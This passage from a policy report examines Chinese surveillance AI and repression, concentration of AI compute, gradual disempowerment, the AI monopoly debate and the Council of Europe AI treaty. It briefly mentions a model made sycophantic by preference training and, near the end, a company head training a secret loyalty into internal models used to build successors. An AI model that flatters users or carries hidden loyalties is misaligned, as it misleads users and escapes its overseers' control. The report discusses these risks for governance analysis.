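Beraja and colleagues tried to rule out that places with more AI were simply better governed. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. This check is not decisive, because the estimate for those bodies is −0.04 against −0.23 for the police, and chance could account for the gap if the two estimates are independent. The police result hardly changed when the economists allowed for past police hiring, which is better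 evidence against the governance explanation. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest either, which fits the idea that the police gained from being able to identify people in the footage.

### What the suppliers gained

In the two years after winning its first police contract in a restive prefecture, a company registered about eleven more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of them were for commercial customers. These companies had not been growing faster beforehand, and there was no sign that competitors without contracts lost out.

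The police's money may matter more than their political motive. Contracts from prefectures that had been quiet boosted commercial software about as much as contracts from restive ones. In restive prefectures, police suppliers had an advantage of 9.8 programs over companies with contracts from other agencies. After the economists adjusted for the size of the contract and the company, the advantage fell to 4.0, with a standard error almost as large. They consider this adjustment excessive because large contracts are one of the ways the police help suppliers. Another may be data. Laursen's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* reports the economists' guess that suppliers benefited from huge amounts of real-world data, and three of the economists had found in earlier work that government data helped companies develop commercial products.

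The economists measured each part of the loop separately. They did not test whether the software that companies wrote after receiving a contract made the police better at preventing protest, so it remains an inference that the loop closes. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also accept that the loop could fail if, for example, entrepreneurs feared that the state would seize their companies.

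### Sales to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. About half of China's sales went to mature democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI, after accounting for their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology. That estimate has a wide range, from about 2 to 42 points. The study found no such pattern in American sales.

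The first part of the Chinese loop seems to hold abroad too. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. For each standard deviation of unrest, the likelihood was 7 percentage points higher in the simplest model and 9 or 10 points higher with further controls. Only the estimates with further controls are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and they barely are. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies, or when countries bought from the United States.

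The economists are more cautious about the purchases' effects. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese systems during unrest also had larger declines in election quality. The economists suggest that a ruler's decision to tighten control could explain both the purchases and the decline, and they found a similar but noisier decline among buyers of American systems. Of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

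Voluntary restraint by American sellers does not explain why China's exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced bans on some sales, and China's exports already leaned that way before the first ban in 2018. In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) called for regulations that would let facial recognition spread around the world "without facilitating autocratization".

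### Surveillance in democracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The Russian case shows how identifying people can discourage protest, which the Chinese statistics could only suggest. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system, on its metro to make paying fares easier. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported being arrested just before major holidays, when they had not yet planned anything.

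A police platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang suggests that control does not depend entirely on better AI. The platform collects biometric, medical, location and communications data, mainly on the Uyghur minority, and some of its cameras run algorithms designed to pick out Uyghurs. Yet simple fixed rules, rather than a trained model, determine whom the police detain. These crude rules make the system more dangerous because they let officials detain large numbers of people on arbitrary grounds.

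Sania and colleagues also found features that could enable abuse in democracies. British police who operate facial-recognition vans decide for themselves what counts as proportionate use. American officers who search a network of licence-plate cameras have to log a reason, but many enter reasons too vague for auditors to check. Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud algorithm, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch, and abandoned it after a series of audits. It was the only one of the six systems that officials had formally dismantled.

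This evidence makes it harder to divide countries into safe democracies and dangerous autocracies, but it does not show that the technology does equal harm in both. The researchers chose systems with plenty of public documentation and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices. They left the safeguards that might counter those features for later work. The export study measured outcomes and found no consistent decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. Amsterdam's audits suggest that one reason may be public oversight, since officials there had to publish the results and could act on them.

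### What a count of protests leaves out

Fewer protests do not necessarily mean that a government has become more powerful. People may stay at home because they fear arrest, because officials have dealt with their complaint, or because they have taken it online. Only the first clearly adds to the government's unchecked power. A government can also gain control over people who would never have protested, as the detentions in Xinjiang show.

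The main Chinese figures also cover Xinjiang only partly. The economists counted contracts signed by prefectures but not those signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's provincial government issued almost 40 per cent of the region's security contracts for AI.

The data cover only facial recognition technology of the 2010s in one country, where the Communist Party already ruled without competitive elections. They are evidence that AI can help an established ruler stay in control, but provide little evidence about whether a newcomer could use it to seize power. The help to established rulers also has limits. In November 2022, after years of police purchases of the technology, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against pandemic restrictions, and the government lifted most of them within weeks.

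### The rights at stake and China's commitments

Matching the faces of protesters interferes with the right to privacy under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The fear of being recognised also discourages people from using their rights to free expression and peaceful assembly. Arresting someone before a holiday because she protested the year before breaches Article 9's ban on arbitrary arrest. Under the three-part test, the police in Heilongjiang would have had to show why they needed a system covering at least 30 million people.

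China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it has only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In Hong Kong, however, the Covenant applied under British rule and continued to apply after 1997. China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001, but that treaty does not protect demonstrations.

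A third treaty does bind China on part of this. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, which China joined in 1981, requires states to guarantee rights, including peaceful assembly, without distinction of ethnic origin. Cameras programmed to pick out Uyghurs clearly fall within its scope. But China rejected the clause that would let other states take disputes under the treaty to the International Court of Justice.

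Russia has been bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since the Soviet Union ratified it in 1973, but Moscow's police still used the city's metro cameras against protesters. Laos ratified the Covenant in 2009 and was buying Chinese "safe city" technology by 2015. The purchase alone did not break the treaty, because a breach would depend on how the police used the system. If China ratified the treaty, people in mainland China would gain a legal claim against such surveillance, but the police might not change what they do.

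## Computing power, money and dependence on a few companies

The Chinese police helped their suppliers grow by buying from them, but most other governments buy advanced AI from companies that are already enormous and answer first to another country's laws. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a summit in Geneva that five technology companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, an AFP report of the speech, gives no source for the figure. It probably comes from the research group Epoch AI, and it measures ownership of computing capacity, which is narrower than control over AI.

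### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* (hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres) gives 71 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The Epoch AI newsletter put the same five companies at about two-thirds, so the share depends on the version of the data. Türk's figure was almost a year old when he used it.

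Google owned about a quarter of the total, or the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips. The other four owned between 11 and 12 per cent each on average. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates. It gives wider ranges for owners about whom there is little evidence. It counts chips by owner, which is often not the company that uses them. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.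 If Google's five million are a quarter of the world's total, OpenAI was using between 8 and 9 per cent.

The 70 per cent therefore includes computing power that the five companies own but rent to others. Two of the best-known frontier developers rent from them, and much of the remaining capacity is used to select adverts and posts for Google and Meta or to serve other cloud customers. A company that rents out computing power can still hold a strong position, especially when it competes with its customer. Google, for example, sells computing power to Anthropic and develops rival models.

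The companies that rent out computing power depend on suppliers too. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, and the five companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Marciniak traces the supply chain further back, to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Every company in the chain needs the others, but some would be much harder to replace. Governments can also use this dependence by banning exports of chips or machines.

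### Spending and revenue

Few organisations can afford to own and rent out computing power on a large scale. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, an unsigned compilation of company figures, puts the capital spending of the five biggest cloud companies at $256 billion in 2024 and $443 billion in 2025, with $645 billion planned for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) later put planned spending at $725 billion for those four companies alone, 77 per cent more than they spent in 2025.

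The leading independent developers earn far less than this, though their revenue is growing very quickly. OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. By late September 2026 its revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, according to a source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Neither figure comes from audited accounts. Together they are less than a fifth of what the four cloud and platform companies plan to spend this year, although much of that spending serves other customers and other businesses.

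Money also circulates among these companies. Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic, which pays them for compute, and Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI while supplying it and competing with it. In TRT World's *Turkish minister warns of AI ‘domination’ as economists decry ‘techno-feudalism’*, the economist Tommaso Valletti says that regulators would never let Apple, Samsung and Huawei own parts of one another's phone businesses.

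### How market position becomes power over people

Marciniak's explanation starts with the cost of compute. Companies that can reserve scarce chips years ahead train better models, better models attract customers, and their money pays for the next generation of models. The same companies often sell cloud storage, office software and search. A hospital that has built its records and security around one company's products will find it expensive to leave, even if a rival offers a better model.

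At that point the supplier's contract begins to work like a set of rules. It can determine which research the hospital may do with a model, how long the supplier keeps the data, and when the supplier may suspend an account. Marciniak calls this private governance. The hospital signed the contract, but its patients and nurses live with the consequences without having had a chance to negotiate.

A university without industrial-scale computing power can study small models, but it may be unable to reproduce a company's claims about its best one. Cloud companies offer universities free credits, which help but may also steer research towards topics that suit the donor's platform. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science. Marciniak asks whether enough independent researchers can still check companies' claims without relying on those companies for the means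 to do it. He does not read the article as a right to unlimited computing power.

A few software suppliers can set the standard for how employers measure performance and rank applicants. Their software may also record keystrokes, location and voice. An employer that dismisses someone on the software's advice stays responsible for the decision, but it may not have the documents that would explain the advice. The model's developer holds some of them, and the cloud provider or the firm that installed the system may hold others. The worker has to get past the contracts between all these companies to challenge the dismissal.

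Marciniak's evidence on jobs and safety comes largely from industrial robots, and the results differ by country. Robots reduced employment and wages in the American regions most exposed to them, while cheaper robots in Japan were associated with higher employment. In one study of warehouses, robots reduced severe injuries but increased minor ones. These findings provide little evidence on whether a concentrated AI industry makes the effects of automation worse.

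States can also become dependent on a few companies. A government may have full legal authority over its schools, police and benefits offices but lack the staff to check the AI systems they use. Under human rights law, it is responsible for those systems' mistakes, but if it can neither inspect nor replace them, it can offer little remedy to the people they harm.

Large electricity users can put pressure on governments too, because they can choose where to build. Housing has been delayed in parts of London where data centres compete for power. But Ohio created a separate tariff to make data centres carry more of the risk, and an environmental court in Chile ordered officials to consider climate change when assessing a data centre near Santiago. Public authorities with good legal powers can evidently still refuse projects or set conditions.

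Marciniak separates a risk to the practical enjoyment of a right from a violation that a court could find, and concludes that none of his mechanisms shows that large technology companies inevitably violate rights. His examples vary in strength, and he does not try to combine them. His practical test is whether the people affected can challenge a decision or go elsewhere. Lawyers and economists call a position that others can realistically challenge "contestable".

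### What European law can reach

European Union law covers parts of this test, but no single law covers all of it.

| Law | What it does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law (Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU) | Forbids a dominant company to abuse its position | Dominance itself is lawful, and cases take years |
| Digital Markets Act (2022) | Puts duties on designated "gatekeeper" platforms before any harm occurs | Covers only the services that the Commission designates |
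| AI Act, Article 27 (2024) | Makes certain users of high-risk AI assess its effects on fundamental rights first | Leaves out most cloud contracts, data centres and partnerships between companies |
| Platform Work Directive (2024) | Gives platform workers information, human oversight and review of automated decisions | Leaves out most other employees |

Fines under competition law have a poor record of changing the largest companies' behaviour. Valletti, a former EU competition official, said that a penalty of $10 billion "didn't change the behaviour of Google at all". The Digital Markets Act was meant to let regulators step in sooner, and it can cover cloud computing. But the Commission named no cloud service in its first list of gatekeepers in 2023, and it did not open investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds until November 2025.

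The AI Act's assessment is also only good practice for now. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even after those dates, a welfare office could complete the assessment properly and still depend on a supplier it cannot replace.

Workers have sometimes gained more through bargaining. The Writers Guild of America won a rule in 2023 that film and television companies cannot require writers to use AI, and Spanish law lets workers' representatives see the rules behind algorithms that affect employment. Governments could bargain too, since they are among the largest customers. Marciniak wants public contracts to include access for auditors, data that the office can move to another supplier, and a credible plan for leaving the current one. A ministry can ask for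 these terms without a new law, though a small country negotiating with Microsoft may not get them.

### When companies and states need fewer people

So far the people at risk are customers, researchers and employees, whom the companies still need. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued that AI could make most people unnecessary to the institutions that govern them, a process they call gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an approving commentary, quotes their warning that this could well happen even if AI improves only step by step and "without any coordinated power-seeking".

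The argument starts with companies replacing workers when machines do the job better or more cheaply, which forces competitors to follow. Workers lose the power to stop production by striking. As wages shrink, ordinary customers spend less, and companies have less reason to please them. The state collects less tax from wages and more from the companies that own AI, so it has less to fear from angry taxpayers. Those companies can use some of their profits to influence policy and public opinion, which helps them earn more. AI may also shape culture in ways that make it harder for people to organise against these changes.

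An example shows how the state's incentives could change. A hypothetical country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and keeps both rates fixed. All amounts are in billions.

| | Now | Midway | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| AI companies' profits | 0 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Other profits | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 120 | 60 |
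| Tax from AI companies | 0 | 80 | 300 |
| Tax from other profits | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 280 | 420 |
| Share that comes from wages | 69% | 43% | 14% |

Suppose the government can spend 5 billion on training that raises all wages by 5 per cent. At first, wages rise by 30 billion and the treasury collects 9 billion more in tax, so the programme pays for itself. Midway, the extra tax is 6 billion, which still just covers the cost. By the end it is 3 billion, and the programme loses money. A government that cared only about its budget would fund the training at the start and stop by the end, although by then it could afford the programme more easily than ever.

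The companies' position, by contrast, grows stronger. If four equal firms earn the AI profits in the last column, each pays 75 billion, or 18 per cent of everything the state collects, and each can threaten to leave. If they are foreign and pay their tax in their home countries, the state is left with 120 billion, less than half of what it raises now. This case may be more realistic for most countries, because they have no frontier developer. The lost revenue would also weaken their duties under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which depend on a state's resources.

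Real governments care about more than their budgets. In a democracy, people without wages can still vote, and a state with 420 billion could pay them generously. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remained one, while several Gulf monarchies that live on oil have never given their citizens an effective vote. The most important factor may therefore be whether strong institutions exist before the new revenue arrives. The comparison with oil is only partial, because every oil state has still needed human soldiers, police and officials.

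Other assumptions are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. But people who lose their incomes may riot, elect governments that ban the technology, or stop buying what the companies sell, and any of these could interrupt the investment on which further progress depends. The table is also based on an assumed fall in wages from 60 to 10 per cent of national income, and no modern economy has had a fall close to that size.

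*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing decisions to machines does not permanently disempower people if they keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. This is close to Marciniak's test, but applied to a whole society instead of one service.

The speed of the change would affect whether those institutions could respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once the two totals are similar, AI would account for nearly all further growth in research. Elections would still follow their calendar, and courts would still hear one case at a time. The paper therefore recommends that governments act beforehand by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping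 frontier AI available to many parties.

Spreading data centres across more countries would give more governments the power to inspect them or shut them down. It would do less to spread ownership, since American cloud companies already build many of their data centres abroad. If the same five companies owned the data centres in twenty democracies, those countries would have some legal control over the hardware but would still depend on the companies for software, staff and the next generation of chips.

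### The case against an AI monopoly

Researchers disagree about whether a few companies will dominate the AI industry. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman reached a similar view in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* and described parts of the supply chain as already monopolies or oligopolies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the market for general-purpose models is not a natural monopoly.

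In a natural monopoly, the cost C of producing a quantity Q in one firm is lower than the cost of splitting it between two:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same towns costs as much as the first. In AI, the duplicated cost is training. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures of $1 billion to train a leading model and $5 billion to run it for a year's users. One firm could serve all those users for $6 billion, while two firms would need $7 billion between them. Goldstein and Salib argue that the extra $1 billion is small compared with the market. OpenAI's revenue, which was above $13 billion in 2025, could have covered the running costs and eight such training runs. This calculation leaves out salaries, research and failed experiments, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose a great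 deal of money, which they attribute to investment in growth.

Goldstein and Salib's more important argument is about fast followers, companies that match the best model some months later at much lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, its best model of 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a far better model released in late 2024. Critics replied that the $5 million did not include the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure doesn't include research either, and that once DeepSeek had published its methods, anyone could repeat the run for that price.

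Following is cheap for two reasons. Developers learn to reach a given level of ability with less computation, about half as much every eight months. They also need far less computation for a slightly weaker model, since each further improvement takes a much larger increase. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the computation behind leading training runs at about 4.5 times a year. Together these rates allow an estimate of what a follower pays. To match the frontier as it stood six months ago, it needs this fraction of the leader's present computation:

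(1 ÷ 4.5^0.5) × (1 ÷ 2^(6/8)) ≈ 0.47 × 0.59 ≈ 0.28

If the leader's training run costs $1 billion, the follower pays about $280 million. If it is willing to be a year behind, it pays about $80 million. A rich company or a medium-sized government could afford either amount, but a university could not. The estimate is rough because it relies on trends that have wide margins of error and date from before developers changed much of their training method.

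Recent evidence supports the idea of fast following, in which competitors soon match the leading models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on hacking skills. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The lead among closed models also changes hands. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis's *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model led alone.

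Prices have fallen as well. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that customers fed into its model o3, and $1.25 for its more capable successor GPT-5 in August 2025. Customers' bills may fall by less, because newer models often use many more tokens per task.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base will give an AI company a lasting lead, as it did for Facebook. Companies now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so how well engineers design those problems matters more than data from users. Too much user data can also do harm. OpenAI found in 2025 that training on users' preferences had made a model flatter them.

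They advise doing nothing about monopoly for now. They think a brief period of high profits rewards the firm that advances the frontier, and that followers then compete those profits away. Barnett (2026) likewise finds little basis for antitrust action in generative AI at this stage, because large platforms compete with one another across the whole supply chain and with specialists in each part of it.

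Goldstein and Salib's argument is weaker outside the market for models. They deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look substantially more concentrated, and they make no prediction about how today's leaders in those markets will fare. A follower that saves 72 per cent on computation still has to rent the rest. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour those models over its customers' models. Competition between models may therefore survive only as long as the five cloud companies and Nvidia find it profitable to serve everyone.

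### Evidence that would settle it

The two sides expect different things over the next few years, and several of them can be checked.

| What to watch | If competition holds | If control is concentrating | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before open-weight models catch up | Stays at some months | Lengthens | 6 to 7 months on hacking skills, October 2026 |
| Companies with a claim to the best model | New ones keep arriving | The number shrinks | About four |
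| Price of a given level of ability | Keeps falling | Levels off as rivals drop out | $10 to $1.25 between o3 and GPT-5, 2025 |
| Five companies' share of compute | Stops rising | Keeps rising | 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024 |

The first three readings currently favour Goldstein and Salib, and the fourth favours their opponents. The delay is the easiest to misread because Epoch can compare only models it can test. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, as Anthropic did for a time with Claude Mythos Preview, the measured delay could stay at six months while the real one grows.

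None of these readings would refute the argument about gradual disempowerment, which does not depend on a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four companies compete fiercely, each taking in $10 trillion a year and keeping 1 per cent of it as profit. They expect less inequality of wealth, because most of the gain goes to the rest of society. But AI would still have automated a meaningful part of the economy, and the four companies' combined profit would be only $400 billion in a world economy of $672 trillion. A state that hoped to replace its lost wage taxes would have to tax consumption, land or energy, or whichever suppliers of chips and power had captured the gains. Goldstein and Salib do not claim that competition solves this, and they favour more public control over AI companies' decisions, including decisions that permanently replace human jobs.

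The share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax that comes from them are better indicators of lost bargaining power, and governments already publish both. Contestability is harder to measure, but a public body could test it by moving one service to another supplier and recording how long the move took, what it cost and which records were lost. If a benefits office could switch suppliers in a month, its supplier's size would matter much less to the people who depend on the office.

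## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024. Lawyers usually call it the first binding international treaty on AI. It would oblige governments to ensure that people can find out when an AI system played a part in a decision against them and why the decision went that way, which they need to know to contest it. It would also require states to protect the separation of powers from misuse of AI, so it addresses the danger of a leader using AI to escape control more directly than older treaties do. By October 2026, however, it had not entered into force, and two of its clauses let governments decide much of what it will cover.

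### Who wrote it and how the text changed

The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, ordered the treaty after a preparatory committee reported in December 2021. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) lists the European Union and eleven states from outside the organisation among the negotiators: Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight people from civil society and industry attended as observers. According to a policy brief by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin (GPPi, 2026), state negotiators let these observers comment on drafts but kept them out of the group that wrote the final text. China, India, Russia and most countries of the Global South did not take part in the negotiations.

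An early draft of the treaty, the 2023 "revised zero draft", covered both public and private actors and excluded only national defence. Its preamble included a call to respect human rights "while taking into due account various economic, security and other interests". The final preamble drops that phrase and names more human rights treaties, including the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The binding articles, however, became weaker, because they let each party choose how to deal with companies, which the United States had wanted to keep outside the treaty, and they exempt national security.

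The states settled these points late. When the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft that December, after the second of three readings, the negotiators had not yet committed to any provision. On 20 March 2024 the ministers' deputies agreed to send the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. The ministers adopted the treaty eight weeks later.

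### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) text has 36 articles. The ones below contain the main duties.

| Article | What a party must do | What the party decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give effect to the treaty, so that work with AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Whether to pass new laws or rely on old ones |
| 4 | Ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations | The means |
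| 5 | Take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions | Which risks to concentrate on |
| 6–13 | Apply seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation | How to fit them into its legal system |
| 14–15 | Provide remedies, information, a way to complain and procedural safeguards | Which systems affect rights "significantly" |
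| 16 | Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Which uses to ban, if any |
| 23–24 | Consult the other parties and report to them | Little, since the parties jointly set the format |
| 26 | Set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance | Which body |

Almost every duty in the treaty is to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report, a party can therefore comply by keeping laws it already has, if they are adequate, and sometimes through administrative or non-binding measures. The drafters also state that they did not intend to create new human rights.

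Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's abstract wording need not make its obligations weaker. Stoyanova reads the treaty in the context of the organisation that produced it. The history of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives some support to this view. The Covenant's articles are also short and general, and courts and UN experts have made them more precise through interpretation, but the AI treaty has no court of its own to interpret it.

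Article 5 is the most relevant to concentration of power. It mentions the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The drafters suggest that parties might look at AI's risks to effective oversight of the executive, to independent media and to fair elections. A government that used AI to pick compliant judges, or to flood opposition newspapers with legal complaints, would be doing what this article is meant to prevent. The duty is weaker than the one in Article 4, because a party only has to take measures that "seek to ensure" the result, so a sincere attempt that failed might satisfy it.

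The treaty does much less to limit economic concentration. Its drafters state that it "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. It does not limit how much compute a company may own or require that a ministry be able to change supplier. The preamble encourages states to consider wider effects on employment, but a preamble imposes no duties.

Under Article 14, a party must ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that affected people get enough information to contest decisions based substantially on them. Those people must also be able to complain effectively to an authority. This would be a real gain for the welfare claimant whose caseworker could not explain a refusal. But the duty applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require a remedy, and the explanatory report allows exceptions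 to the transparency rules for public order and security. The explanatory report also suggests that public interest organisations may be able to complain where national law lets them. That could help when harm is spread across many people, each too lightly affected or too poorly informed to act alone.

Under Article 16, risk assessment starts before a system's first use and continues for as long as the system operates. Each party's measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must also provide for records and, where appropriate, testing before release. Article 16(4) calls on each party to consider banning uses that it finds incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself forbids no use of AI outright. The drafters leave each party to judge which uses are incompatible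 and whether to ban them, and they advise it to provide for reversing any ban later.

The parties supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, discuss problems and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. Under Article 29, parties that disagree must negotiate or choose some other peaceful means. At the signing, commentators quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* criticised the lack of enforcement mechanisms. Article 35 also lets a party leave with little more than three months' notice, so the treaty offers little protection against a government that has decided to get rid of its critics.

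### The choice over private companies

Article 3(1) divides AI activities by who carries them out. Under (a), a party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, including companies that supply services under a government contract. Under (b), it must "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do so by applying Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22), which contain the treaty's principles, remedies and rules on risk, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

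The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists declarations by three signatories as of October 2026. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The EU will use its AI Act to apply the principles and obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union, including American developers with European customers. The other signatories had not yet chosen, including the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

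Critics think the choice undermines the treaty. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* on the political science blog The Loop, calls it a "get-out clause". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the research report behind GPPi's work on the treaty, expects it to limit the treaty's effectiveness. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argues that companies cannot predict their duties when each country may define them differently, and that this is especially serious because private firms play such a large part in developing AI.

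The negotiators give two answers in the explanatory report. First, they insist that every party must address risks from private actors and that only the means can vary. Second, they expect states that choose other measures to change their approach as their regulation of companies develops, and the public declarations let everyone see what each state has promised. The flexibility also helped diplomatically, because the ministers had invited states with very different traditions of regulating business, and the United States would probably not have signed a treaty with a uniform rule.

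Article 3(1)(b) imposes a real obligation, so calling it an exemption goes slightly too far. But the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures as a way of meeting it. A government could point to its AI companies' promises, and other parties to the treaty could not easily show a breach. If the head of a company trained a secret loyalty into a model, Norway would have to treat the case under the treaty's rules on democratic institutions, risk assessment and remedies. Ukraine's obligations in such a case are unclear.

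Article 3(3) also affects this case by leaving out research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a company releases the system, its design has to comply in principle. The plotters Forethought describes, however, rely on powerful models that a company keeps to itself and uses to build their successors. The text does not settle whether the exemption covers such models. A lawyer could argue that a model running a company's research is already in use, or that it is still in development because nobody outside has had access to it.

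### The national security exemption

Under Article 3(2), the treaty's national security exemption, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. These activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and must respect the country's democratic institutions and processes.

Opinio Juris calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to any type of entity. A private contractor working for an intelligence service therefore benefits from it as much as the service does. Javadi and Hoxtell both count it among the treaty's main weaknesses.

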